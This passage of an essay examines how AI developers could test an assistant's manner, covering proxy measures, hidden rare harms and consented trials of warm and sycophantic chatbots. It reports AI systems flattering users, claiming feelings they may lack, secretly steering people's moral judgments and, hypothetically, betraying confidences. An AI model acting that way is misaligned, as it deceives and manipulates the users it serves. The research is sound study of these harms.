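| 10 million | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.55 points |
| 100 million | 0.06% | 10% | 0.45 points |

The 50% in the first row is an average of two extremes, since an untested pick gives the worse setting either to everyone or to no one. Even after the best test, there is a 1.1% chance that nearly everyone gets the worse setting. But when this happens, A and B are almost always nearly equal, differing by about 0.03 points on average, so the mistake does little harm.

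For the same reason, Feit and Berman advise companies to use whichever version did better, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This is good advice for choosing between two settings that cost the same to run, but not for deciding what to tell the public. A developer that announced "our tests show that questioning users is better" after finding a tiny difference could easily be wrong.

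The exact size of the test hardly matters. With 10,000 people per arm, the developer gets 98% of the possible gain.

### Whether the effects are realistic

These numbers depend on s/σ, which is 20 in the example. That value looks reasonable at first, since the ratio is about 16 for websites and 24 for display advertisements in Feit and Berman's data.

Other evidence suggests that most online changes do much less. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, draw on experience with tens of thousands of A/B tests and put the usual improvement at under 1%. They consider it a large win if a site raises the share of visitors who buy something by a twentieth, from 5% to 5.25%. That change is only about 0.01 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the average gap between A and B in the example.

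Small tests can exaggerate effects. An earlier study of 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sites, with about two to three million users each, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

Effects were smaller still at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 1,466 experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The measured effects on how often people found what they were looking for had a standard deviation of 0.063%, part of which was noise. If each test split its users evenly, these figures imply that s/σ was roughly 1,600. According to *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX* (2026), the noise in large experiments at Meta also probably varies more than the true effects do.

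With a ratio of 1,600, the best test for a billion users has about 23 million people per arm, or nearly 5% of users in total. It leads to the worse setting 10% of the time and gains 0.51σ per user. That gain is almost as large as before in units of σ, but σ is now only about 0.01 points, so the gain is less than a hundredth of a point. The choice of setting matters less when effects are this small, but an untested pick is still no better than a tested one.

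They do make testing harder for small developers. With 100,000 users and a ratio of 100, the best test uses a fifth of all users and gains 0.32σ, but the developer still picks the worse setting one time in four. If a test also costs money and one option already looks better, it may not be worth running. In one medical example, *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* found that for fewer than 3,000 patients, it was best not to run a trial.

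Experiments on buttons and search results may be a poor guide to the effects of changing an assistant's manner. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people clearly preferred some versions of an assistant to others, even with about 50 volunteers per version. A difference detectable in groups that small is probably at least 0.4 standard deviations, which would put s/σ near 3. But those versions were deliberately very different, and the volunteers rated them immediately, whereas many other things affect how a quarrel looks a month later. The ratio for moral outcomes is therefore probably well above 3, but nobody knows whether it is closer to 20 or to 1,000.

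The Bing data also suggest that the example is too favorable to untested changes. It assumes that A and B are equally promising, but a developer often compares a new idea with a setting that has been in use for some time. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that the average idea in their data made Bing very slightly worse, so Microsoft would have lowered Bing's quality by adopting every idea.

### When the measure is a poor guide

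A developer can't measure everything that matters about a couple's quarrel, so it has to use a proxy, such as how users rate the advice or whether the couple are still together.

Let σ now refer to a setting's effect on what truly matters, and let *ρ* be the correlation, across possible settings, between that effect and the setting's effect on the measure. If *ρ* is 1, the measure ranks settings perfectly. If it is 0, the measure is useless, and if it is negative, settings that do better on the measure tend to be morally worse.

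If the test is large enough to remove nearly all noise, the average gain is 0.56ρσ. The gain is proportional to ρ because a setting that is one standard deviation better on the measure is, on average, only ρ standard deviations better morally.

The chance that the morally better setting wins is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives this result in two halves. The chance that a change improves both the measure and the true goal is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), and the chance that it worsens both is the same. The measure favors the better setting in both cases, so the two chances add up to the total.

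| ρ | Chance that the better setting wins | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.56σ |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.51σ |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.28σ |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.17σ |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.3 | 40% | −0.17σ |

Even a measure with an excellent correlation of 0.9 picks the wrong setting one time in seven. A measure with a correlation of −0.3 picks the wrong setting more often than a coin toss would.

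When ρ is negative, a larger test does more harm, because the developer picks the wrong setting more reliably. With the original ratio of 20 and ρ at −0.3, a test of 1,000 people per arm leaves users 0.14σ worse off on average, and one of 316,000 leaves them 0.17σ worse off. Similarly, Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, found in simulations for Netflix that a larger test made the company more likely to launch a change that had no effect on its true goal, unless the measure tracked that goal perfectly.

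Medicine offers an example of a misleading measure. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that nobody had verified that this saved lives. A randomized trial that began in 1987 compared the drugs with a placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs did suppress the extra beats, but by 1989 more patients were dying on two of them than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped giving those two. A trial that counted only heartbeats would have favored the drugs.

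The measures that companies use may be poor predictors of long-term effects. Tripuraneni and colleagues examined 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three short-term measures that experts thought relevant to long-term user satisfaction. The correlations between the observed results and the true long-term effect were 0.03, 0.17 and 0.26, and the best combination of the three reached 0.30. Noise in the tests accounts for some of this weakness. But long-term satisfaction is probably easier to track than whether advice was fair to a user's partner.

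### Better measurement of fewer people

A developer can often gain more by improving the measure than by adding people. Suppose it could interview both partners a month after the quarrel, with their consent, and that this raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.8. With s/σ still at 20, about 260 couples per arm would match the gain from the test of 316,000 people per arm with the poorer measure. If the interviews were three times as noisy, the developer would need about 2,300 couples per arm. If the effects were as small as Bing's, it would need about 115,000 per arm even without the extra noise, which is far too many to interview.

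Chou suggests combining a good but noisy measure with a more sensitive one that reflects the goal less closely. In a set of Netflix tests, the company cared more about what people played than what they clicked, but clicks were about six times as sensitive. The best mixture gave clicks 52% of the weight in a test with 5 million people per arm, but about 10% in a test with 25 million per arm, where the play data were more reliable.

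To find such weights, a company needs past tests in which it measured both outcomes. An AI developer would need a similar record for moral outcomes, and until it has one, it can only guess at ρ. Suppose it thinks that 0.5 and −0.3 are equally likely. The average is 0.1, so a single comparison still has a small expected gain of about 0.06σ. But a developer that relies on the same measure for a hundred settings would repeat the same kind of mistake, so its errors would not cancel out, and there would be a 50% chance that its whole testing program was making the assistant worse.

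People may also disagree about ρ because they disagree about morality. Two people with different views on when couples should stay together can accept the same data on separations and still disagree about which setting did better.

### Harms that an average hides

The model adds up everyone's scores, so even a perfect measure of each person's outcome would not show which setting the developer should choose. Suppose setting B raises the scores of nine users in ten by 1 point and lowers the tenth user's score by 5. The average rises by 0.4 points, so B scores higher. But if the people it harms are mostly those with violent partners, the developer should not give it to them, however much everyone else gains.

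Rare disasters are even easier to miss. Suppose B drives one additional user in 100,000 into a severe mental health crisis. That would be 10,000 people among a billion users, but only about three in an arm of 316,000. If one user in 10,000 would have such a crisis anyway, the developer would expect about 35 cases in B's arm and 32 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. If B instead harmed one user in a million, there would be a 73% chance that it harmed nobody in the test.

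A small test can reveal a setting that has a huge effect on the average. Azevedo and colleagues found a few such changes at Bing, including one that had a measured improvement of 1.5%, more than 20 times the standard deviation. They therefore recommend running more and smaller tests. But a setting that harms one person in 100,000 barely moves the average, so the developer has to look for that harm directly, for example by having clinicians read conversations in which users seem to be in danger.

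The model also leaves out how long harm lasts. People in the test do as well on average as they would have done with an untested pick, but someone who stays with a violent partner because of bad advice doesn't recover when the developer switches to the better setting. Lasting harm is a reason to keep the test small, but not a reason to prefer an untested release, which would expose about 1,600 times as many people to the same risk. With 10,000 people per arm instead of 316,000, the developer exposes 97% fewer people and gives up about 2% of the gain. Feit and Berman say that other methods are needed where a bad choice has very serious consequences, as in clinical trials.

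Some settings should not be in the calculation. Suppose an assistant secretly told users' partners what the users had said about them, and this ended enough quarrels to raise the average score by 2 points. This setting would probably win in the model. But people have a right not to have their confidences betrayed, and a benefit to other users doesn't cancel that right. No value of n or ρ will identify such a setting, so the developer has to exclude it beforehand.

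## Trials of warm and flattering AI with consenting volunteers

The worked example depended on two unknown numbers: how much an assistant's manner affects people's lives, and how well quick measures track that effect. Several research teams have begun trying to estimate both by randomly assigning paid volunteers to AI models with different characters and following them for days or weeks. Unlike the Facebook and Reddit experiments, these trials got participants' consent first, and they are the closest existing thing to a randomized comparison of value settings.

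### Turning warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied how strongly a model should encourage a bond with its user. A strongly relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in the user's life, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

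The researchers could have instructed the model to be warm, but users can undo an instruction by asking the model to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that had only been told how to behave shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. In a trial, shifts like that would make the arms less distinct.

The team therefore changed the model from the inside. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *a* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the next layer receives

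a + λv

where *λ* sets the strength. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it gets the full dose of warmth, and negative values make it colder.

To find v, the team built about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. It then adjusted v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding replies less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The team left the rest of the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged. After this, simulated requests to change style moved the model by less than a quarter of a point.

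In a preliminary study, 297 people noticed a steady increase in warmth as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. The vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the main trial used. The warmer models were probably also more flattering, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

### What four weeks changed

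The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people took part in a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

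The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
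| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm models lost most of their early lead because people gradually tired of them and came to like the cold ones more. But attachment grew, with sadness at the end of the week increasing in every arm, and faster with warmer models, though most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood.

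Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A gambler, for example, may no longer enjoy the game but be unable to stay away. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more and liking it less as the month went on. They estimated that for every 23 people who got a warmer model instead of a colder one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is a pair of trends in ratings, not a diagnosis. The estimate also partly repeats the finding that liking for the warmer models fell on average.

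People liked the model best, and became most attached to it, when its warmth was set to a strength of about 0.5, while the warmest version put some of them off. The team also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model at a strength of about 0.28. A developer that kept adjusting its assistant to please users might therefore end up near the level of warmth that makes them most attached.

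The team detected no effect on health. They combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and well-being into two scores. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more, as people who discussed their personal lives ended the month 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people who debated policy.

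### Why a one-session test would have misled

A developer that ran a one-session test would have seen the 11-point lead and probably chosen the warm model. After 20 sessions, the lead had shrunk by nearly two thirds. If it kept shrinking by the same amount each session, it would disappear in about two more weeks, but it might equally well level off.

Testing only a single session would also have missed most of the later changes. A month of warm conversation increased people's intention to seek AI companionship and their belief that AI systems really are conscious, but a single session with the warm model had no significant effect on either a month later. The belief about consciousness matters for a value setting because a model that claims feelings and experiences may be misleading its users.

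But even in a month-long comparison, the warm model would have scored higher again if the developer had measured only how much people wanted to come back. The trial was informative because the researchers measured enjoyment, attachment and health separately and could see that they did not rise and fall together.

Someone could still argue from these results that users shouldn't be denied a warm model. After a month, people found it slightly more enjoyable and were in no worse health. People also get attached to radio hosts and fictional characters without harm. The opposing argument is that a company shouldn't cultivate an attachment that does the user no discernible good, especially if the company profits when the user comes back.

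### Three weeks of flattery

Kirk and colleagues varied flattery only as a side effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied it deliberately. Their three-week trial included 1,364 Americans, whom they recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and had four arms:

- A sycophantic AI supported the user's views and reasoning.
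- A neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
- A challenging AI questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments.
- A control group got no AI.

All three AI versions ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. Because language models tend to flatter, the researchers had to add a second step to remove affirming phrases from the neutral version's replies.

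Volunteers in the AI arms had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do damage because the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

After these conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more understood than people who had talked to either of the other versions. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice. A company choosing a version by any of these measures would have picked the sycophantic one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

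The team named four main outcomes in advance, and flattery clearly affected only one of them. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the sycophantic arm than in the neutral arm. Flattery had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, on their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or on how favorably they compared themselves with the average person.

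The result in the paper's title came from a separate measure, outside these four, that the researchers had listed beforehand but labeled exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than a main outcome. People in the sycophantic arm rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral arm. The difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, but stayed significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If you picked one person at random from each arm, the one with the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. People in the two arms spent about the same amount of time with others.

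Ibrahim and colleagues think the drop happened because friends seemed worse in comparison with the AI. In the neutral arm, people felt clearly better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, but in the sycophantic arm this gap almost disappeared. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because the trial randomized which AI people got, not how understood they felt.

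Another possible explanation is that complaining to a sycophantic AI made people think worse of the person they complained about. The team found no sign of this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than people who talked to the neutral AI did, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Myra Cheng, a member of the team, had earlier found with other colleagues that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

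The choice of comparison assistant may affect the result. A neutral assistant neither flatters nor challenges people. For the woman who asks about her quarrel, an assistant that merely stops praising her may help her partner less than one that asks what he would say. To find out, a developer would have to include both versions in its test.

In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

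So letting users choose their own setting, a seemingly respectful alternative to a randomized comparison, would probably give many of them the flattering AI. That isn't necessarily wrong, because some people know they want comfort. But these participants chose after three exchanges with each AI, knowing nothing about the possible effects. A developer could tell users what longer trials have found before they choose, though nobody knows how many would change their minds.

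### Other trials and their null results

OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab recruited 981 people for a trial of this kind, in which they used ChatGPT for four weeks. OpenAI said the aim was to find out how features such as the model's personality affect users. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

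Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But people who are struggling may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that the chatbot hurt them. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, so the null result may not generalize to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

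In Google DeepMind's trial *Tailored to you*, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One group used a plain model, another used a model that had access to their earlier conversations, and a third used one that had access to their answers to a long questionnaire. Personalization made no significant difference to how close people felt to the model, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it or whether they regretted what they had shared, although many people fear that personalized AI creates attachment and dependence.

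Participants in every arm did feel closer to the model each day. The researchers reasonably attribute this to repeated use, but they had no arm without an AI, so something else, such as getting used to the study, may explain part of the increase.

After the trial, people whose model was given their questionnaire were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people with the plain model, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

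In a larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most talked about their health, career or relationships, and the rest talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 60% in the hobbies group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. But the personal advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

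This trial also compared two value settings by giving some people a model with detailed safety instructions and others a model with minimal instructions. The difference in instructions had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice or how often the model gave potentially harmful advice. A developer that had added the detailed instructions for everyone might easily have assumed that they worked.

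In studies of loneliness, the results depend heavily on the comparison and the length of the test. In a one-week experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than they had just before. Longer trials that compared chatbots with other activities found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to 21 days of either the companion chatbot Replika or word games, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students. A chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, and only students who texted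 another student became less lonely.

These trials suggest that an assistant's manner has little or no average effect on well-being over a few weeks. The choice of manner could still matter, since the average gap between two settings in the worked example was only about 0.06 standard deviations, slightly larger than the smallest effect Kirk and colleagues could rule out for emotional health.

### What it costs to ask first

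Participants in these trials knew they were taking part in research. Kirk, Ibrahim, and Guingrich and Graziano obtained informed consent, and so did OpenAI and MIT, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Volunteers could consent without knowing which version they had. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell them during the trial, and Google DeepMind told them afterwards.

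The teams also took precautions that would be hard to combine with a secret test:

- Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which would end the session and alert the researchers. People used it only for technical problems.
- Google DeepMind first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotions in a conversation, and they changed its instructions before the main trial. Afterwards, participants could ask the company to delete their data.
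- Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every reply and replace the harmful ones. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

Most volunteers stayed to the end. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of people in the AI arms completed all 12 conversations. Paying volunteers is not a serious obstacle for a large developer either. OpenAI and MIT paid each participant $100, or just under $100,000 in total.

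A panel of this size can also be large enough. By the formula from the worked example, a trial with about 800 people per arm would achieve 82% of the possible gain. Kirk and colleagues measured people's health before and after the trial, which removes much of the variation between individuals. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, this cut the noise by about half. With half the noise, 800 people per arm would achieve about 94% of the possible gain, assuming that the questionnaire captured everything that matters.

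These trials weaken the case for testing an assistant's manner on customers in secret. Meyer excuses missing consent only where asking for it would ruin the results, and these trials got useful results from people who had agreed to take part. Volunteers may behave differently because they know they are being studied, but this applies in every arm of a trial, so it needn't bias the comparison between arms.

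A volunteer panel also does not depend on Meyer's argument. Premise 1 is false for these volunteers, because nobody was about to give them the coldest or most flattering version anyway. It was false for the Reddit experiment too, but unlike the Reddit users, the volunteers agreed to take part, knew they were talking to an AI and could leave. A developer can therefore test a setting before deciding whether to impose it on anyone, instead of defending a secret test as no worse than an untested release.

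Consent still has limits. Someone who agrees to discuss a friendship with an AI can't fully consent to being flattered if she doesn't know the researchers are testing flattery, and her friend hasn't consented to anything. If the flattery is mild and the trial is short, a general warning beforehand and a full explanation afterwards seem enough, but they would not be enough for a setting that the researchers expected to break up friendships.

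### What paid volunteers cannot show

People in these trials talked to an AI because they were paid to, usually about subjects from a list. Exhausted carers like Ruth and Tom, who seek advice because they are desperate, may react more strongly. A developer could reduce this problem by inviting its own users to join a panel and bring their own questions, but those who accepted might still be unusual.

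The trials also lasted only three or four weeks, which is long for a test of a chatbot but short compared with a friendship or a marriage. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know whether the drop in satisfaction would grow over months or level off. Longer studies mostly observe people who chose their own habits. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with humans. Such a study can't easily show whether the AI replaced human contact or filled a gap that was already there. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups, but that nobody has measured how much of it AI causes in the population.

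Developers can't wait years for every answer, because the model would be retired before the trial ended. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT while Ibrahim and colleagues were still running experiments on it. Results about a style of response, such as flattery, may carry over to a newer model better than results about a particular version, but someone has to test whether they do.

The most serious gap in these trials is that they can miss rare harms. Even if none of the 1,996 people who talked to Kirk and colleagues' models suffered a particular harm, its true rate could be as high as about one in 670, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be one or two people in a trial of this size. Safeguards make the problem worse, because a filter that removes dangerous replies also prevents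 researchers from seeing their effects. With a panel of volunteers, OpenAI could have learned that users were becoming attached to HH, its flattering version of GPT-4o, but it would probably have missed the few people whom HH harmed most.

If the effects of an AI's manner on people's lives were as small as those of the changes at Bing, a panel would be nearly useless even for estimating average effects. With 800 people per arm and measurements before and after, the developer would get less than 4% of the possible gain.

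Nearly all the researchers' measurements were users' own reports, which can be inaccurate even about their own conversations. Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did so. Warmer models did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average, even though they produced more reported sadness. In *Tailored to you*, people with the model that remembered them reported no more self-disclosure than the others, although a count of their messages suggested that they increasingly revealed more.

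Volunteers are less reliable when they report how they treat others. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their social lives, but someone whose AI always took her side could be satisfied while her friends found her harder to be around. Also interviewing a friend or partner, as in the worked example, would shrink the pool of volunteers, but it would give some say to people who never chose the assistant.

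## Ethics classes and a moral-advice chatbot: trials that change moral views

The trials with paid volunteers mostly measured outcomes such as loneliness, attachment and health. People may disagree about how much these outcomes matter, but few would call it progress if an assistant made its users lonelier. An assistant can also change what its users think is right, and two experiments measured changes of that kind. In one, philosophy students bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. In the other, people judged other people's behavior differently after talking to a chatbot for five minutes. It is much harder to find out whether any of these changes was for the better.

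### Fifty minutes on meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, and the rest covered the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. They then discussed the argument with a teaching assistant for fifty minutes. The charity groups did the same with an article against spending money on luxuries when it could save lives.

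About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for the 495 students who had paid with their ID cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but students bought meat somewhat less often, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the several weeks that the receipts covered.

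The assignment was only partly random. In the spring, most students ended up in their group more or less by chance, but in the fall the researchers had less control over enrollment. Teaching assistants chose their own topic, and all those who taught the meat groups were vegetarians. A second test also found no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in both groups 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian meal. But students used only a third of the vouchers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

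The same team ran a follow-up in 2019, in which 730 students discussed the Rachels article (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*). Meat's share of their larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, but held steady among 226 students who had not taken the courses. The study didn't randomly assign students to the two groups, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one. Meat purchases fell about as much among students whose teaching assistants were not vegetarians, so the first study's result probably didn't depend on having a vegetarian teacher.

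Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The researchers had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. They also describe an experiment in which Jalil and colleagues (2020) taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year. The psychologist Nina Strohminger suggested to Scientific American that another nudge might undo the effect of the Riverside class.

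### A chatbot that argued toward the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short scenarios, such as one about a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work, and rated the behavior from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same scenario again. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and secretly tried to shift the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

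If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, for example by bringing up harm the person had overlooked. At exactly 5, it picked one of the two directions at random. It had instructions to sound neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing.

The table shows the average ratings, including those that 47 of the participants gave about two weeks later.

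| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

So the same person could become stricter about one scenario and more lenient about another. The chatbot had little lasting effect on people's ratings of how severely the wrongdoer deserved to be punished.

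The immediate shifts are probably real, but the lasting ones are less certain. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, this drift looks just like persuasion. To check for it, Teng and colleagues looked at scenarios that people had rated above 5 before a harmless chat. Those ratings held steady over the five minutes but fell over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, and they don't report how much of it was left.

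It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the chatbot's arguments. Five minutes of balanced discussion might have made people's ratings more moderate too, and the study can't rule that out because its control group chatted about cats. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same scenario without pushing in either direction.

The sample was small and young, and the result for strictness rests on only 26 people. Unlike an ordinary assistant, the chatbot had a target for every conversation. The study therefore shows how a developer could change people's views on purpose, but it provides little evidence about how far a typical value setting changes them by accident.

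### Influence that ratings don't reveal

Participants liked the two kinds of conversation about equally and found the chatbot about equally convincing in both. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the steering. That may be true, but it is unclear what "convincing" means in a chat about cats, and the researchers don't report asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

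*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) offers some support from a different task, in which people ranked options with an AI's help. Personalizing the AI changed people's choices without detectably changing how they evaluated it, except that some reported feeling more influenced. This suggests that developers who want to detect influence should ask people about it directly and compare their views before and after using the AI, because satisfaction scores may not show it.

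### Change and improvement

The Riverside trial gives fairly good evidence that a class changed what students bought. To conclude that it made them behave better, we also need the premise that buying less factory-farmed meat is better. The strong arguments for that premise come from philosophy and from evidence about how animals live on farms, not from the receipts.

The receipts also don't show whether students came to hold their views for better reasons. Eric Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had the largest effect and rational argument the smallest, while his co-authors gave reason a bigger role. Opinions and purchases were only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.13 between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of purchases that contained it. Some students may have understood the argument and acted on it while others copied a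 classmate, and their receipts would look the same in either case.

Teng and colleagues' result is even harder to call an improvement or a decline. The researchers warn of manipulation, but the chatbot's main instructed goal was to make each rating "more justified and more reflective". Some people may have thought of something they had missed. The researchers measured how far each rating moved in the chatbot's direction, which doesn't show whether the chatbot enlightened or misled someone.

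A developer that compares value settings will face the same problem, that a change in people's moral views may not be an improvement. More data may not solve this, for three reasons.

### Counting burgers takes a side

Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic for two reasons. Philosophers who write about it widely, though not unanimously, agree that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat, so good reflection should push students toward eating less of it, if it pushes them at all. The researchers also needed a behavior they could count, and meals are easier to count than acts of kindness.

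These are sensible reasons, but the outcome measure already contains a moral judgment. A cattle rancher could accept every figure in the study and still consider the philosophy class's effect harmful.

The problem is worse when a trial has to pick a winner. Suppose the university had wanted to know which of the two classes improved its students more. Counting burgers would favor the class on meat, and counting donations might favor the class on charity. The researchers didn't count donations, but they did ask whether students planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. The charity groups were slightly less inclined than the meat groups to say they did. The charity students may have resented the challenge, or the article may have broadened their idea of what counts as a luxury. Even a large, well-randomized trial would not have shown the university which of these outcomes to count.

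The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such statements *mixed claims*, meaning empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes lower well-being" is an example, because measuring well-being requires a view of what living well means. "The class improved students' conduct" is also a mixed claim, while "the class reduced meat purchases" is an ordinary factual one.

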